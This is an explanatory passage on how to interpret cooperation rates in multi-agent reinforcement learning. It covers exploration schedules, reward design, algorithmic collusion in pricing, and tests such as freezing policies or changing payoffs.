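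In Perolat and colleagues' study, the sustainability measure reflected different behavior at different stages of training. Agents collected apples that regrew only if other apples remained nearby. At first they moved at random and collected apples inefficiently, leaving plenty, so sustainability was high. After about 900 episodes they harvested well enough to destroy the supply, and at the low point they collected less than half as many apples as when they had acted at random. Total reward and sustainability later recovered, while peacefulness fell, because agents learned to knock one another out of the game with a beam, which left fewer of them harvesting at any moment.

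### How people and agents differ

People in public goods games often contribute about 50% of their endowment at first and less as they learn from their earnings. A learning agent's cooperation rate can follow the same curve just because the agent explores less over time. Leibo and colleagues and Perolat and colleagues both started training with ε, the probability of choosing an action at random, at 100% and lowered it steadily to 10%. On that schedule, an agent that had two actions and favoured defection from the beginning would cooperate 50% of the time at first and 5% at the end, averaging 27.5% over the decline, even if its estimates never changed.

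Learning can also produce behavior that looks socially motivated. Ezaki, Horita and colleagues (2016) showed in *Reinforcement Learning Explains Conditional Cooperation and Its Moody Cousin* that simple reinforcement learning can reproduce conditional cooperation, including a "moody" form in which a player's response to others also depends on the player's own last move. Horita, Takezawa and colleagues (2017) found support for this account in *Reinforcement learning accounts for moody conditional cooperation behavior*, which studied people playing a prisoner's dilemma and a public goods game.

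High cooperation rates can result from the reward that researchers choose. In *SocialJax*, agents in Clean Up earned a total of 0 when each learned from its own reward and 970 when all learned from the group's total. They earned the most, 1,780, when each valued another agent's reward half as much as its own, perhaps because a fully shared reward makes it hard to tell whose action helped. Hughes and colleagues also raised cooperation by adding Fehr and Schmidt's inequality aversion to the reward. Researchers give these agents such preferences directly, whereas they have to infer people's preferences from their choices.

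### Checking a cooperation rate

If cooperation declines with longer training, the agents were still learning and the earlier rate was temporary. A stable rate is harder to interpret, because agents can settle on a strategy even when a better one exists. Economists who study pricing algorithms call collusion "genuine" if the threat of punishment keeps prices high, and "spurious" if the algorithms have failed to discover that undercutting a rival would be more profitable. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) describes spurious collusion that lasts. To tell the two kinds apart, a researcher can freeze one agent's policy and train a new agent against it. If the new agent earns more by defecting, the original pair was not in equilibrium.

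Switching exploration off stops agents from cooperating at random, but exploration has already affected what they learned. Weng and Lee (2026), in *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained 900 agents that shared one neural network, then turned learning off and measured cooperation over the last 5,000 steps. Agents that had explored more during training cooperated much less, especially when the payoffs favoured defection. Splitting the agents into ten groups with separate networks reduced this drop in cooperation, so cooperation depended partly on how many agents shared a network.

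Pairing an agent with a partner that always defects shows whether its cooperation depends on being reciprocated, but researchers should look at the order of its choices as well as its cooperation rate. Win-stay, lose-shift cooperates with such a partner in half of the rounds because it switches to defection after being exploited and back to cooperation after mutual defection. With the payoffs above, it loses 0.1 per round on average while the defector gains 0.75. An agent that can still learn should eventually stop cooperating with this partner. New partners also matter in other settings. *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025) cites evidence that high prices collapse when pricing algorithms meet opponents they did not train with.

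Changing the payoffs and retraining the agents tests whether cooperation depends on the incentives. If T is raised from 1.5 to 2.1 in Barfuss and Meylahn's game, it is still a prisoner's dilemma with 2R > T + S. But (T − R)/(R − P) rises to 1.1, so win-stay, lose-shift cannot be stable however much the agents value the future. Grim could remain stable, but with 10% exploration it produces only 7% cooperation. If the retrained agents still cooperated 86% of the time, the most likely explanations would be that they had not finished learning or that their reward already included the partner's payoff.
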